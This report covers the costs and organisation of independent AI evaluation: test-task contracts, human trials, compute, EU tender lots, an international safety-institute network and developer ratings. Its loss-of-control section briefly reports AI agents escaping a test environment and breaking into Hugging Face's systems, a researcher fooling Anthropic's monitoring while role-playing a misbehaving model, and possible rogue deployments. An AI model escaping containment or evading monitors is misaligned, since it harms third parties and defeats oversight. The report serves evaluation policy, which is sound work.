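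Building test tasks takes many hours of such work. One AISI contract, worth £950,000, covered chemistry and biology tasks, scoring guides, expert grading and a record of how well human experts perform. Another paid £400,000 for a set of automated chemical and biological tests. Finding and managing suppliers also costs money. AISI (2025) hired the consultancy Capgemini for just over three months to help it contract evaluation developers, at a price of £1.875 million, almost twice the value of the £950,000 contract.

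The price of a human trial depends on what the participants have to do. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) gives a price of £210,281 for a randomised trial in which people with different levels of biology training attempted a laboratory task with help from an internet search, a language model or a human expert. DSIT (2025) agreed to pay £5 million for participants and a platform for 40 to 60 simpler studies, an average of £83,000 to £125,000 each. About 20 of these were uplift studies, with some 200 people working for four hours apiece. The £5 million does not cover the researchers who design the studies and analyse the results.

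Computing for a reliable test of AI agents costs much more than for a single run, because agents' performance varies from run to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 running nine models once through nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. On one customer-service benchmark, performance could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed eight times.

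Tests that simulate a whole workplace cost more. One set of experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), which looks for misbehaviour in simulated settings, cost about $160,000 in model calls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen dramatically, but the cost of running benchmarks has stayed level or risen. This is because evaluators want to test the newest models, which are larger and write out much longer reasoning.

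Evaluators also have to protect what developers show them. DSIT bought £150,000 of penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a client's systems, for up to 20 AISI applications a year. The cost of secure premises is unclear, but it would probably be far higher.

### Replacing tests that models have mastered

A test loses value as models improve. Esposito and Zhang express the value of a single task for comparing leading models as

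value = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ peaks when the task is about as hard as the best models can manage. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the task has already reached developers or their models, for example through training data. A task of ideal difficulty with an exposure of 0.5 is therefore worth half as much as a secret task of the same difficulty.

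Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a new task rises faster than its difficulty, because so few people can write the hardest ones. The pay data fit this assumption but don't prove it. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live tasks secret while publishing how the evaluator wrote and checked them. A fund could require its suppliers to do both.

Their formula is less suited to safety tests. If no model can complete any step of a simulated attack, the test cannot rank models, but it provides some reassurance about all of them. Once every model can complete the attack, evaluators know that the models have a dangerous capability but can no longer measure how fast it is growing. Evaluators therefore need to commission a replacement before models master the old test.

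### Biological and chemical misuse

Biological testing needs people who know which steps novices fail at when they try to make a pathogen, and laboratories where volunteers can attempt harmless versions of those steps. It also needs tight security, because a realistic set of questions and answers could help an attacker.

A few organisations do much of this work. SecureBio (2026) won a European contract for biological evaluations after an earlier one from the American government's centre, and Anthropic has also named it as an evaluator. Imperial College's commercial arm ran the British laboratory trial. If SecureBio lost several key staff, governments and developers on both sides of the Atlantic would be affected immediately.

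There seems to be less evaluation capacity for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as fewer evaluators advertise expertise in them. Laboratory trials are also slow to organise, so a fund might get more from paying a university to keep a trained team and volunteers ready than from commissioning each trial separately.

### Cyberattack

Cybersecurity has the most suppliers. When DSIT sought a partner to study models' hacking skills and ability to act alone, it received 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) values the contract at £5 million and names Rethink Priorities UK as the winner. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%.

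Many bidders can write a hacking exercise, but fewer can build one that resembles an attack on a defended organisation. Stotles' *AISI DSIT offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement* describes a contract for private exercises that simulate an attack from start to finish, and for tests of how easily outsiders can bypass an agent's safeguards. Methods for critical infrastructure are less mature. DSIT (2026) paid £348,959 for six months' work on identifying and monitoring the risks of using advanced AI there.

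The test environment needs strong security because the model may attack it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A small firm with excellent hackers may be unable to contain a frontier model, so a fund could build shared, isolated facilities for its suppliers.

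### Loss of control

Testing for loss of control requires researchers who understand how companies train, use and monitor their models. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, and studied incidents that companies had reported privately. One researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies it assessed could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

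METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and AISI can do parts of this work, but they compete with developers for the same few researchers. Limited access constrains them even more. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. More money would have helped only if OpenAI had also allowed more time, people and access.

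Goyal and colleagues tested how far other resources can replace access to a model's inner workings. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of this access each network had, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Some access was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models, while extra queries and computing helped only modestly. Queries and computing mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently.

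The fairness experiment used small classifiers trained on artificial data, so its results may not carry over to frontier models. Still, they suggest that without the developer's help, a fund could do a lot for fairness testing but much less for detecting deception.

### Manipulation

Testing whether a model can manipulate people requires psychologists, statisticians and many participants, but usually no classified information. Recruitment is not the main obstacle, since Prolific, which supplies AISI's volunteers, agreed to provide between 400 and 25,000 people for a single study of human impacts.

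Those studies use tasks of 10 to 90 minutes, which could show whether a model changes someone's opinion in an afternoon, but not whether months of conversation make a lonely person dependent on it. Researchers lack the capacity to run long studies, which are expensive and lose participants. They also can't ethically expose vulnerable people to a model they expect to harm them, so they will have to rely partly on developers' records of real use.

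### Everyday harms in use

Everyday harms include unfair decisions, bad advice, and products that disabled people cannot use. The same model may draft emails in one company and screen job applicants in another, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that only the second use may need an independent evaluation. Evaluators therefore need interviewing skills and knowledge of the particular hospital, school or workplace. They also need to protect personal records more often than state secrets.

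The organisation using a model often lacks the information an evaluator needs. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system. When the state auditor asked for that data, the agency failed to provide it completely or on time, which impeded later audits. In other cases, nobody has collected the data.

Universities, consultancies and civil-society groups can do this kind of fieldwork, and they far outnumber specialists in loss of control. Few also have the technical skill to test a frontier model, so a fund could pay for joint teams, as the European AI Office has done.

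### How funders have divided their money

The European AI Office issued a €9.08 million tender for technical assistance in six lots, five of them for specific risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The sums below come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, except the last, which is the total minus the others.

| Lot | Sum | Contractor |
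|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, with SecureBio, SaferAI and others |
| Cyberattack | €2 million | Unclear |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unclear |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead unclear; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
| Sixth lot, not tied to one risk | About €1.1 million | Unclear |

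The first three risks receive 70% of the money that the AI Office allocated by risk. METR also advises the office on loss of control, but it is unclear whether it does so under this tender.

These sums are small for the work involved. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of risk modelling, test development, adversarial testing and briefings by six organisations. The funding averages €600,000 a year, or €100,000 per organisation if they share it equally. Technopolis Group, whose partners include the Dutch research institute TNO and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, has until the end of 2028 to do similar work on sociotechnical risks for two-thirds as much money.

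The contractors support an office with its own staff and legal powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that more than 40 people work in the office's AI safety unit. The European Commission's contract notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, explains that the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. A modest European test could therefore have more effect than an expensive one whose results a developer can ignore.

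Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered much larger sums for individual projects. In its request for proposals on capability evaluation, open until 2025, it expected grants to typically range from $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. It wanted new tests in four areas: automating AI research, adapting to hostile environments, undermining human oversight, and carrying out cyberattacks. Biology was not on the list, but applicants could propose other tests if they explained how the capability could lead to a catastrophe. The request also covered research on how to evaluate models and how to give outsiders secure access to them.

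In its 2024 call for evaluations, Anthropic first asked for tests that would help it apply its own safety policy, including tests for weapons, hacking and autonomy. It also invited work on bias, over-reliance and other effects on society, but did not announce a total budget.

### An illustrative budget for $100 million

The following one-year budget is illustrative. It is based on an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound and on five developers each releasing six model versions a year, which matches the average of two months between releases.

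| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | 200 people at an assumed $250,000 each | $50.0 million |
| New sets of test tasks | 10 at £950,000 | $12.4 million |
| Replacement sets | 5 at £950,000 | $6.2 million |
| Human trials | 10 laboratory trials at £210,281, plus a £5 million participant contract | $9.2 million |
| Studies of everyday use | 10 at £348,959 | $4.5 million |
| Computing | 30 model versions at about $196,000 | $5.9 million |
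| Security | £150,000 of penetration testing, plus an assumed $5 million for premises | $5.2 million |
| Administration and reserve | Remainder | $6.6 million |

The computing figure covers eight runs through nine agent benchmarks (about $36,000) and $160,000 of simulated alignment tests for each version. The price for studies of everyday use is taken from the British work on critical infrastructure, which is only a rough guide to the cost of studying a school or hospital.

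Pay and computing affect the total most. If the fund had to pay specialists $400,000 each to compete with developers, staff would cost $80 million and the fund would have to drop most of its other work. If longer tasks made computing ten times as expensive, computing would cost about $59 million. Doubling the number of laboratory trials would add only $2.7 million. Free computing from developers would save money, but it would keep evaluators dependent on developers, which a fund is meant to end.

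Dividing the 200 specialists in the same proportions as the European lots would give 50 to cyberattacks, 45 each to weapons and loss of control, and 30 each to manipulation and everyday harms. Under Stein and colleagues' assumption about team sizes, covering one threat at five developers at once could take 60 people, so even a $100 million fund would have to stagger its work or assign smaller teams to some developers.

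### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

Open Philanthropy put catastrophic risks first because they could threaten billions of lives and because existing tests were too easy to measure them. Some developers have promised to pause or strengthen security when their models reach a dangerous level of capability, but they can keep that promise only if someone can tell when this has happened. The priority also makes economic sense because no single customer has much reason to pay for a test that might prevent a pandemic, whereas a bank that loses money when its chatbot gives bad advice has a reason to pay for testing.

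Kalkar and colleagues argue that this priority leaves the public with little information about harms that are already happening. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Most unfair hiring decisions and harmful conversations would fall far below that threshold. In their view, a system built around such risks lets developers set the agenda even if its evaluators are formally independent. Businesses that use AI also need evidence about their own circumstances. In one survey, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business.

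The disagreement is partly about probabilities that nobody can measure well. Suppose $10 million of testing lowered the chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in 10,000. It would save 100 lives on average, twice as many as a $10 million programme that prevented 50 suicides. If it lowered the chance by only one in 100,000, it would save ten, and the suicide programme would be the better choice. People who put catastrophe first also tend to stress that society can learn from ordinary harms and correct them, but might not recover from the worst ones.

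Brundage and colleagues take a middle position, wanting audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, as well as social harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. This is a sensible description of what the whole field should examine, but it does not cover how an administrator should divide a limited budget.

Shortages of people and access are a practical reason to fund both. Once a fund has hired the few available specialists in loss of control, and they have seen as much as developers will show them, another $5 million may achieve little there for a year or two. The same money could pay for ten more studies of hospitals, schools or employers, which draw on different people and often need less from the developer. In the illustrative budget, giving up 18 of the 200 specialists would pay for twice as many of these studies. Even someone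 who cares mainly about catastrophe could accept that trade while the evaluators they most want to hire are still in training.

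## International evaluation networks and how they are paid for

Few specialists can test for the worst risks, so governments could get more from them by sharing tests instead of each writing its own. Government institutes formed an international network in November 2024, partly to share tests. The network still appears to rely on staff and equipment that members choose to lend.

### The network and its members

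The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), they agreed to cooperate on research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and help for other countries. They planned to share results "as appropriate", which lets each member withhold any results it chooses. The statement set no budget or voting rules and created no secretariat.

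The United States was the first chair of what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members adopted that name in December 2025, and Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members had just completed their first guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The French institute separately advised evaluators with little money to ask first what decision a result would change, and to start with quick tests.

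### The joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They used three public benchmarks, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages.

In Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), three institutes ran the same public tests on one model. On mathematics, Singapore's institute first got a score of 89.9% and the US institute got 96.4%. By sharing code and logs, the teams traced the gap to how their software read the answers and how long a response they allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On reading comprehension, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, with the highest from the US institute, which had spent extra time on its prompts. If three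 competent institutes can differ this much on easy public tests, a single institute's score for a dangerous capability deserves some caution.

In February 2025 Singapore led a test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Swahili. Network members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. It also reports that literal translation was not enough, because prompts have to fit the local culture to be realistic.

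In July 2025 the members published a test of AI agents in which the United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better of the two agents behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or misusing a tool. Each agent attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each, so a difference of two percentage points between languages is about three tasks.

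The institutes also tried using AI models as judges, which would be much cheaper than paying people. The models' grades differed from human grades on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language, and were usually too lenient. A network that tests in many languages therefore still has to pay native speakers.

In the same exercise, the British institute, the European AI Office and Australia tested two other models on hacking tasks. They found that results from ten attempts per task were hardly more certain than results from five, and that letting an agent write 5 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 2.5 million barely improved its success. Evaluators could use less computing power by making fewer attempts, but newer agents can work productively for much longer and may need the higher token limit.

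Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running a model in any of the exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them, and Kenya's work was scored with Singapore's methods. Canada is rich, so national income can't be the whole explanation, and the records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published since July 2025.

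### The $11 million pledged at the launch

It is easy to mistake the "more than $11 million" announced at the network's launch for its budget. The money was for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated images that criminals use for fraud or sexual abuse. Members had written a *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* to guide such work. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists the pledges:

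| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

Counting only one year of the Korean and Australian money, the pledges add up to $11.27 million, which explains the headline figure. None of the pledges was for a secretariat or joint tests. The American share also covered wider work on responsible AI in developing countries. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, so it is unclear how much of that share was spent.

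### What a network needs money for

A network needs a secretariat to schedule tests, keep records and settle disagreements over methods. Experts from three institutes met every week during the pilot, and involving ten would take more organising. Britain now does much of this work as coordinator, which is convenient for the other members, but a new British government could decide to stop.

Shared test sets would be a larger expense. The network published the prompts from its 2025 language test. Developers can now train on them, so members would have to keep writing and translating private replacements. The agent test alone required translating about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools.

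Members also need a secure way to exchange results. The pilot teams could freely share logs of a public model doing school mathematics, but logs from a biological weapons test might help an attacker. Canada's institute recommends being open about an evaluation's aims and methods but keeping dangerous datasets and jailbreaks secret. Members would need protected computers and vetted staff to exchange them.

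Countries without an institute need money for salaries and computing as well as travel. Adan and colleagues studied 12 AI evaluation projects concerning Africa and found that all relied on temporary resources. The team behind IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, had to combine five short-term sources of support. But computing is not always the obstacle. Researchers in Barcelona used scans from hospitals in five African countries to evaluate a medical AI system on a single consumer-grade graphics card. The African hospitals supplied the images but did not design the study or analyse the results.

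As an illustration, a network with a budget of $10 million a year might spend $2 million on a secretariat, $4 million on private test sets, $1.5 million on secure systems and $2.5 million on places for five countries without an institute. These sums would be small compared with the cost of running the larger institutes.

### Ways to share the cost

Each member currently seems to pay for its own work. Australia, for example, drew on its national science agency and several private organisations for the agent test, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). No country can block the others by refusing to pay, and the agent test went ahead without the United States. But the members that can afford to run models have the most influence over methods, and each can withhold its own results.

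Assessed contributions would give the network a steadier income. Each country would owe a share set by a formula, usually based on the size of its economy. Based on rough 2025 GDP figures, the United States would owe about 47% of the $10 million and the European Union 31%, counting France only once. Kenya would owe about $20,000. If the United States stopped paying, everyone else's bill would nearly double. The network could cap each share at 22%, as the United Nations does for its regular budget. But the cap would reduce both the American and the European share, so the other members would have to pay about two and a half times as much from the start.

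A large contributor could threaten to leave unless the network dropped a test or delayed a report. It helps to separate votes from payments, as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does by charging members according to GDP but giving each member one vote. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that larger contributors have sometimes sought influence to match their payments and have mostly failed. An AI network would probably face more pressure than CERN, because physicists rarely produce findings that embarrass a member's leading companies.

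Donors are better placed to pay for poorer countries' participation. Sunbird AI in Uganda paid for computing with a Hewlett Foundation grant and kept control of its benchmark, data and publication. Donors can't easily suppress a government's results, but they decide which work gets started. Knight and Omidyar funding, for instance, went to work on synthetic content and would not have covered a test of hacking.

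Developers could afford the whole $10 million, but the network has no legal power to charge them. They could stop voluntary payments after an unwelcome result. Even if national laws made them pay, they could demand confidentiality before giving the network access to an unreleased model, and so keep its findings from the public.

A mix of funding sources would limit these problems. Capped national contributions could cover the secretariat and secure systems, and donors could pay for places, while each institute kept paying for its own tests. The members would also need a rule letting any institute publish its own findings without the others' consent, except for details that would help an attacker. Otherwise a single government could block a report even if it had paid for none of the work.

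### The 2023 proposal for a consortium

Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an organisation that would include developers and private evaluators and work with governments. It would set standards, advise regulators and certify evaluators for particular risks.

Developers would apply to the consortium before training an advanced model. The consortium would classify the model mainly by the computing power used to train it. Evaluators would continually search the most powerful models for unexpected dangers, and would assess less powerful ones just as rigorously with established tests. If they found a new danger, the consortium would warn other developers and could coordinate a response, such as a joint pause.

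The proposal deals with conflicts of interest in three ways. The consortium would assign evaluators according to their strengths, at prices it set, so developers could not choose a lenient one. It would try to keep evaluators anonymous to the developers they tested. Organisations with a real or apparent conflict could be passive members, without a say in decisions or standards.

Assigning evaluators is the most convincing of these measures. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that anonymity may be unrealistic, because evaluators and developers know each other well, and that fixed prices might need an exemption from American competition law. Passive membership would keep developers from voting on their own tests, but evaluators could still keep fees high and newcomers out if they voted on prices and on how many competitors to certify. Two of the proposal's contributors worked at Apollo Research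 and SaferAI, which might have received such work.

The proposal suggests borrowing its governance model from CERN, where funders set the budget and broad aims while scientists control much of the daily work. It does not settle who would provide the money. Developers could pay evaluators, who would pass on part of their fees as dues, or governments could contribute. Gruetzemacher and colleagues worry that governments would threaten to cut funding to get their way.

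A year later, governments formed their own network without developers as members. Excluding developers avoids some of the consortium's conflicts of interest, but the network can't assign or certify evaluators, so it doesn't stop developers from choosing who tests them.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to seek a "Manchester Compact", an agreement that would include independent checks, during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. In a letter quoted by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the UK AI Security Institute had warned him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was apparently speeding up development.

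Burnham wants countries to agree on four "guardrails", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. It is unclear who would choose or pay the experts, or whether a developer could refuse them.

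Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and promised it would publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The offer could help countries that cannot afford their own testers, but they would depend on British priorities and might get only a summary of the results.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. Other governments may doubt this, since Britain invests in AI companies and has accepted computing credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain also plans to reach an international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks drag on, it could be a long time before British law requires independent checks on developers.

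The G20 works by consensus, so one government could weaken the text on independent checks. It also has no permanent secretariat, and another country will take over the presidency after 2027, so a compact would need a lasting organisation and budget to do the checking. The existing network could do some of this work, though its members Singapore and Kenya are not in the G20.

### Secrecy, rivalry and missing countries

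The public has so far learned little about particular developers from the joint tests. Vij and colleagues named the two models in the language test but did not reveal which model got which score, and Seah and colleagues did not name the models in the agent test. Withholding these details was reasonable for studies of method and probably made cooperation easier, but it meant that a customer or regulator could not use the results to decide which model was safer.

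Governments will probably be most reluctant to share the tests that matter most for security. A classified question about making a pathogen could reveal what a country's scientists know, and a newly found jailbreak could help another state attack the model's users. The United States may prefer to share such material only with Britain, because the two have already tested models together. NIST (2026) announced in February that its AI centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Every member has national interests, but most of the companies whose models need testing are based in the United States.

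China does not belong to the network, although its companies make the best downloadable models. Members can test those models without China, but China could dismiss an alarming result from a group it has no say in. Letting China join would make some joint findings more widely credible, but other members would probably share fewer secrets. To avoid this, the network could keep its most sensitive tests among a few members and open its work on methods to everyone.

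India is also missing, which has already made testing harder. The institutes included Hindi and Telugu in the agent test without an Indian member, and the AI judges' grades differed from human graders' most often in those two languages and Swahili. An Indian institute could have supplied more native speakers to check the AI judges' grades and write tasks that reflect how people in India use AI agents.

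## Independent ratings of frontier developers

The governments' joint tests did not tell the public which developer had done better. Raters try to make that comparison, mostly from public documents.

Three ratings cover most of the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices as a whole. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), presents ratings by SaferAI, a French nonprofit, that cover only companies' written policies for managing catastrophic risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University, measures how much companies disclose about their models and about how people use them.

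### How raters grade a company

Raters first turn a broad idea such as safety into indicators, which are specific questions they can ask about every company. One of Stanford's 100 indicators is whether a developer names the outside parties it hired to evaluate risks. Five of the 13 companies did, and Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not. The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators in six domains. SaferAI uses 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

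The Future of Life Institute collected documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026 and sent a 35-question survey to nine companies, five of which answered. The survey asked about financial and governance ties between each company and its outside evaluators. The institute concluded that payment by developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, limited the independence of their outside tests.

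Stanford's team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, and the team compiled reports on six others with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. On average, the agent missed information that people had found on eight indicators per company, but it found information that people had missed on 13. Agents could therefore make ratings cheaper. Using Anthropic's model to search for evidence about Anthropic and its competitors creates a possible conflict of interest, but the researchers checked everything the agent found.

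Some ratings involve more judgement than others. Two members of Stanford's team independently decided whether each company satisfied each indicator, and they agreed 89.4% of the time. SaferAI's researchers give each criterion a score from 0 to 100%, and colleagues check the scores for consistency. For the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts award letter grades to whole domains, and each grades only the domains they know about.

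Raters may then let companies respond. Wan and colleagues sent companies their provisional scores, and the corrections and clarifications that followed raised the average by 9.7 points, to 40.7 out of 100. This stage corrects mistakes and can bring out new information, but it favours companies that can spare staff to argue their case.

Publishing the reasons for a score lets readers check it. SaferAI gives a quotation and an explanation for each of its 780 scores. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Confidentiality may protect reviewers from pressure, but readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or one gave an A and another an F.

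### Recent results and the raters' interests

In July 2026 Anthropic came first in the AI Safety Index with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The industry did worst on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that category.

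Much of the Future of Life Institute's wealth comes from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, so the companies it rates have little financial influence over it. But low grades help the institute argue for regulation, which gives it a motive to be harsh. When the previous grades appeared, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants", according to The American Bazaar. Outside reviewers award the grades, which reduces the risk of bias, but the institute chooses the reviewers. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

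SaferAI's scores from December 2025 are even lower. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the Emirati company G42 24%, while the median of 12 companies was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 51% if it copied the best commitment any peer had made on each criterion, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard.

It is unclear who pays for SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI belongs to a consortium that advises the European AI Office. It also helped write G42's framework, which it ranks third. G42 may deserve its ranking, since people who know the criteria can write a policy that meets them, but SaferAI is in a similar position to an auditor who reviews accounts after advising on them. SaferAI discloses that it helped, but it is unclear whether G42 paid.

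In Stanford's index, also from December 2025, the average score fell to 41 from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall probably came from stricter questions, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training.

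It is also unclear who funded Stanford's index. The index aims to get companies to disclose more, and European lawmakers drew on an earlier edition when writing transparency rules for AI models. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, joined Google in October 2025. The paper states that the scores were final by then and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. Readers could better judge the conflict of interest if they also knew when he and Google began discussing the job.

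Ratings can go out of date quickly. SaferAI's paper scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. By May, the policy had reached version 3.3, and Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. SaferAI updated its ratings in July.

### How weights decide ranks

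Suppose company A scores 80 on security and 40 on risk assessment, while company B scores 50 and 65. A rater calculates each total as

total = security weight × security score + risk assessment weight × risk assessment score

With equal weights for security and risk assessment, company A scores 60 and company B scores 57.5. If security counts for 30% and risk assessment for 70%, A scores 52 and B scores 60.5. A comes first whenever security counts for more than about 45%, so a rater could decide which company ranks first just by choosing the weights.

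Real rankings can be just as sensitive to weighting. SaferAI weights four dimensions equally, and Anthropic ranks above OpenAI mainly because it scores 49% on governance to OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted for 10% and the other three dimensions for 30% each, OpenAI would lead by 32.9% to 31.3%.

When every indicator is worth one point, topics with more indicators count for more in the total score. Stanford's index has 12 indicators on how companies acquire training data and five on risks, so full disclosure about data acquisition earns more than twice as many points as full disclosure about risks. This weighting is reasonable for an index of transparency but would be strange for a measure of safety.

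The AI Safety Index gives its six domains equal weight but lets reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within a domain. This lets experts focus on what they consider important, but two reviewers may grade the same company differently because they weight the indicators differently. Some rankings also depend on tiny differences in score. Z.ai ranks one place above Alibaba Cloud, with 0.88 to 0.87, even though Alibaba Cloud's letter grades match or beat Z.ai's in every domain.

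Raters could publish the underlying scores so that readers can set their own weights. They could also report which ranks stay the same under reasonable changes to the weights, and treat companies as tied where their order keeps changing.

### How far the ratings agree

Five companies appear in all three ratings:

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 | Stanford, December 2025 |
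|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind (Google at Stanford) | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |

The AI Safety Index, SaferAI and Stanford ratings all put Anthropic first and xAI last. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.9 between the AI Safety Index and each of the other two, and 0.7 between SaferAI and Stanford. Two random orderings of five companies would have a correlation of at least 0.9 about 4% of the time.

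However, the ratings are not independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for one domain, and all three raters read many of the same company documents, so misleading documents could skew all three ratings.

The raters disagree mostly because they measure different things. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which counts more than written policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made firmer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's policy left it more discretion. DeepSeek scores slightly higher than Meta in Stanford's transparency ratings but fails the AI Safety Index, perhaps because it discloses a fair amount about how it builds its models but has no published safety framework.

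### Whether grades change companies' behaviour

The best evidence that ratings change behaviour concerns disclosure. For the 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft. Earlier research had found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the White House they would protect their models had published nothing about how they did so. Wan and colleagues credit their index with prompting some of the new disclosures.

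The effect can fade, however. Only seven companies submitted reports to Stanford in 2025, down from 14 the year before. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

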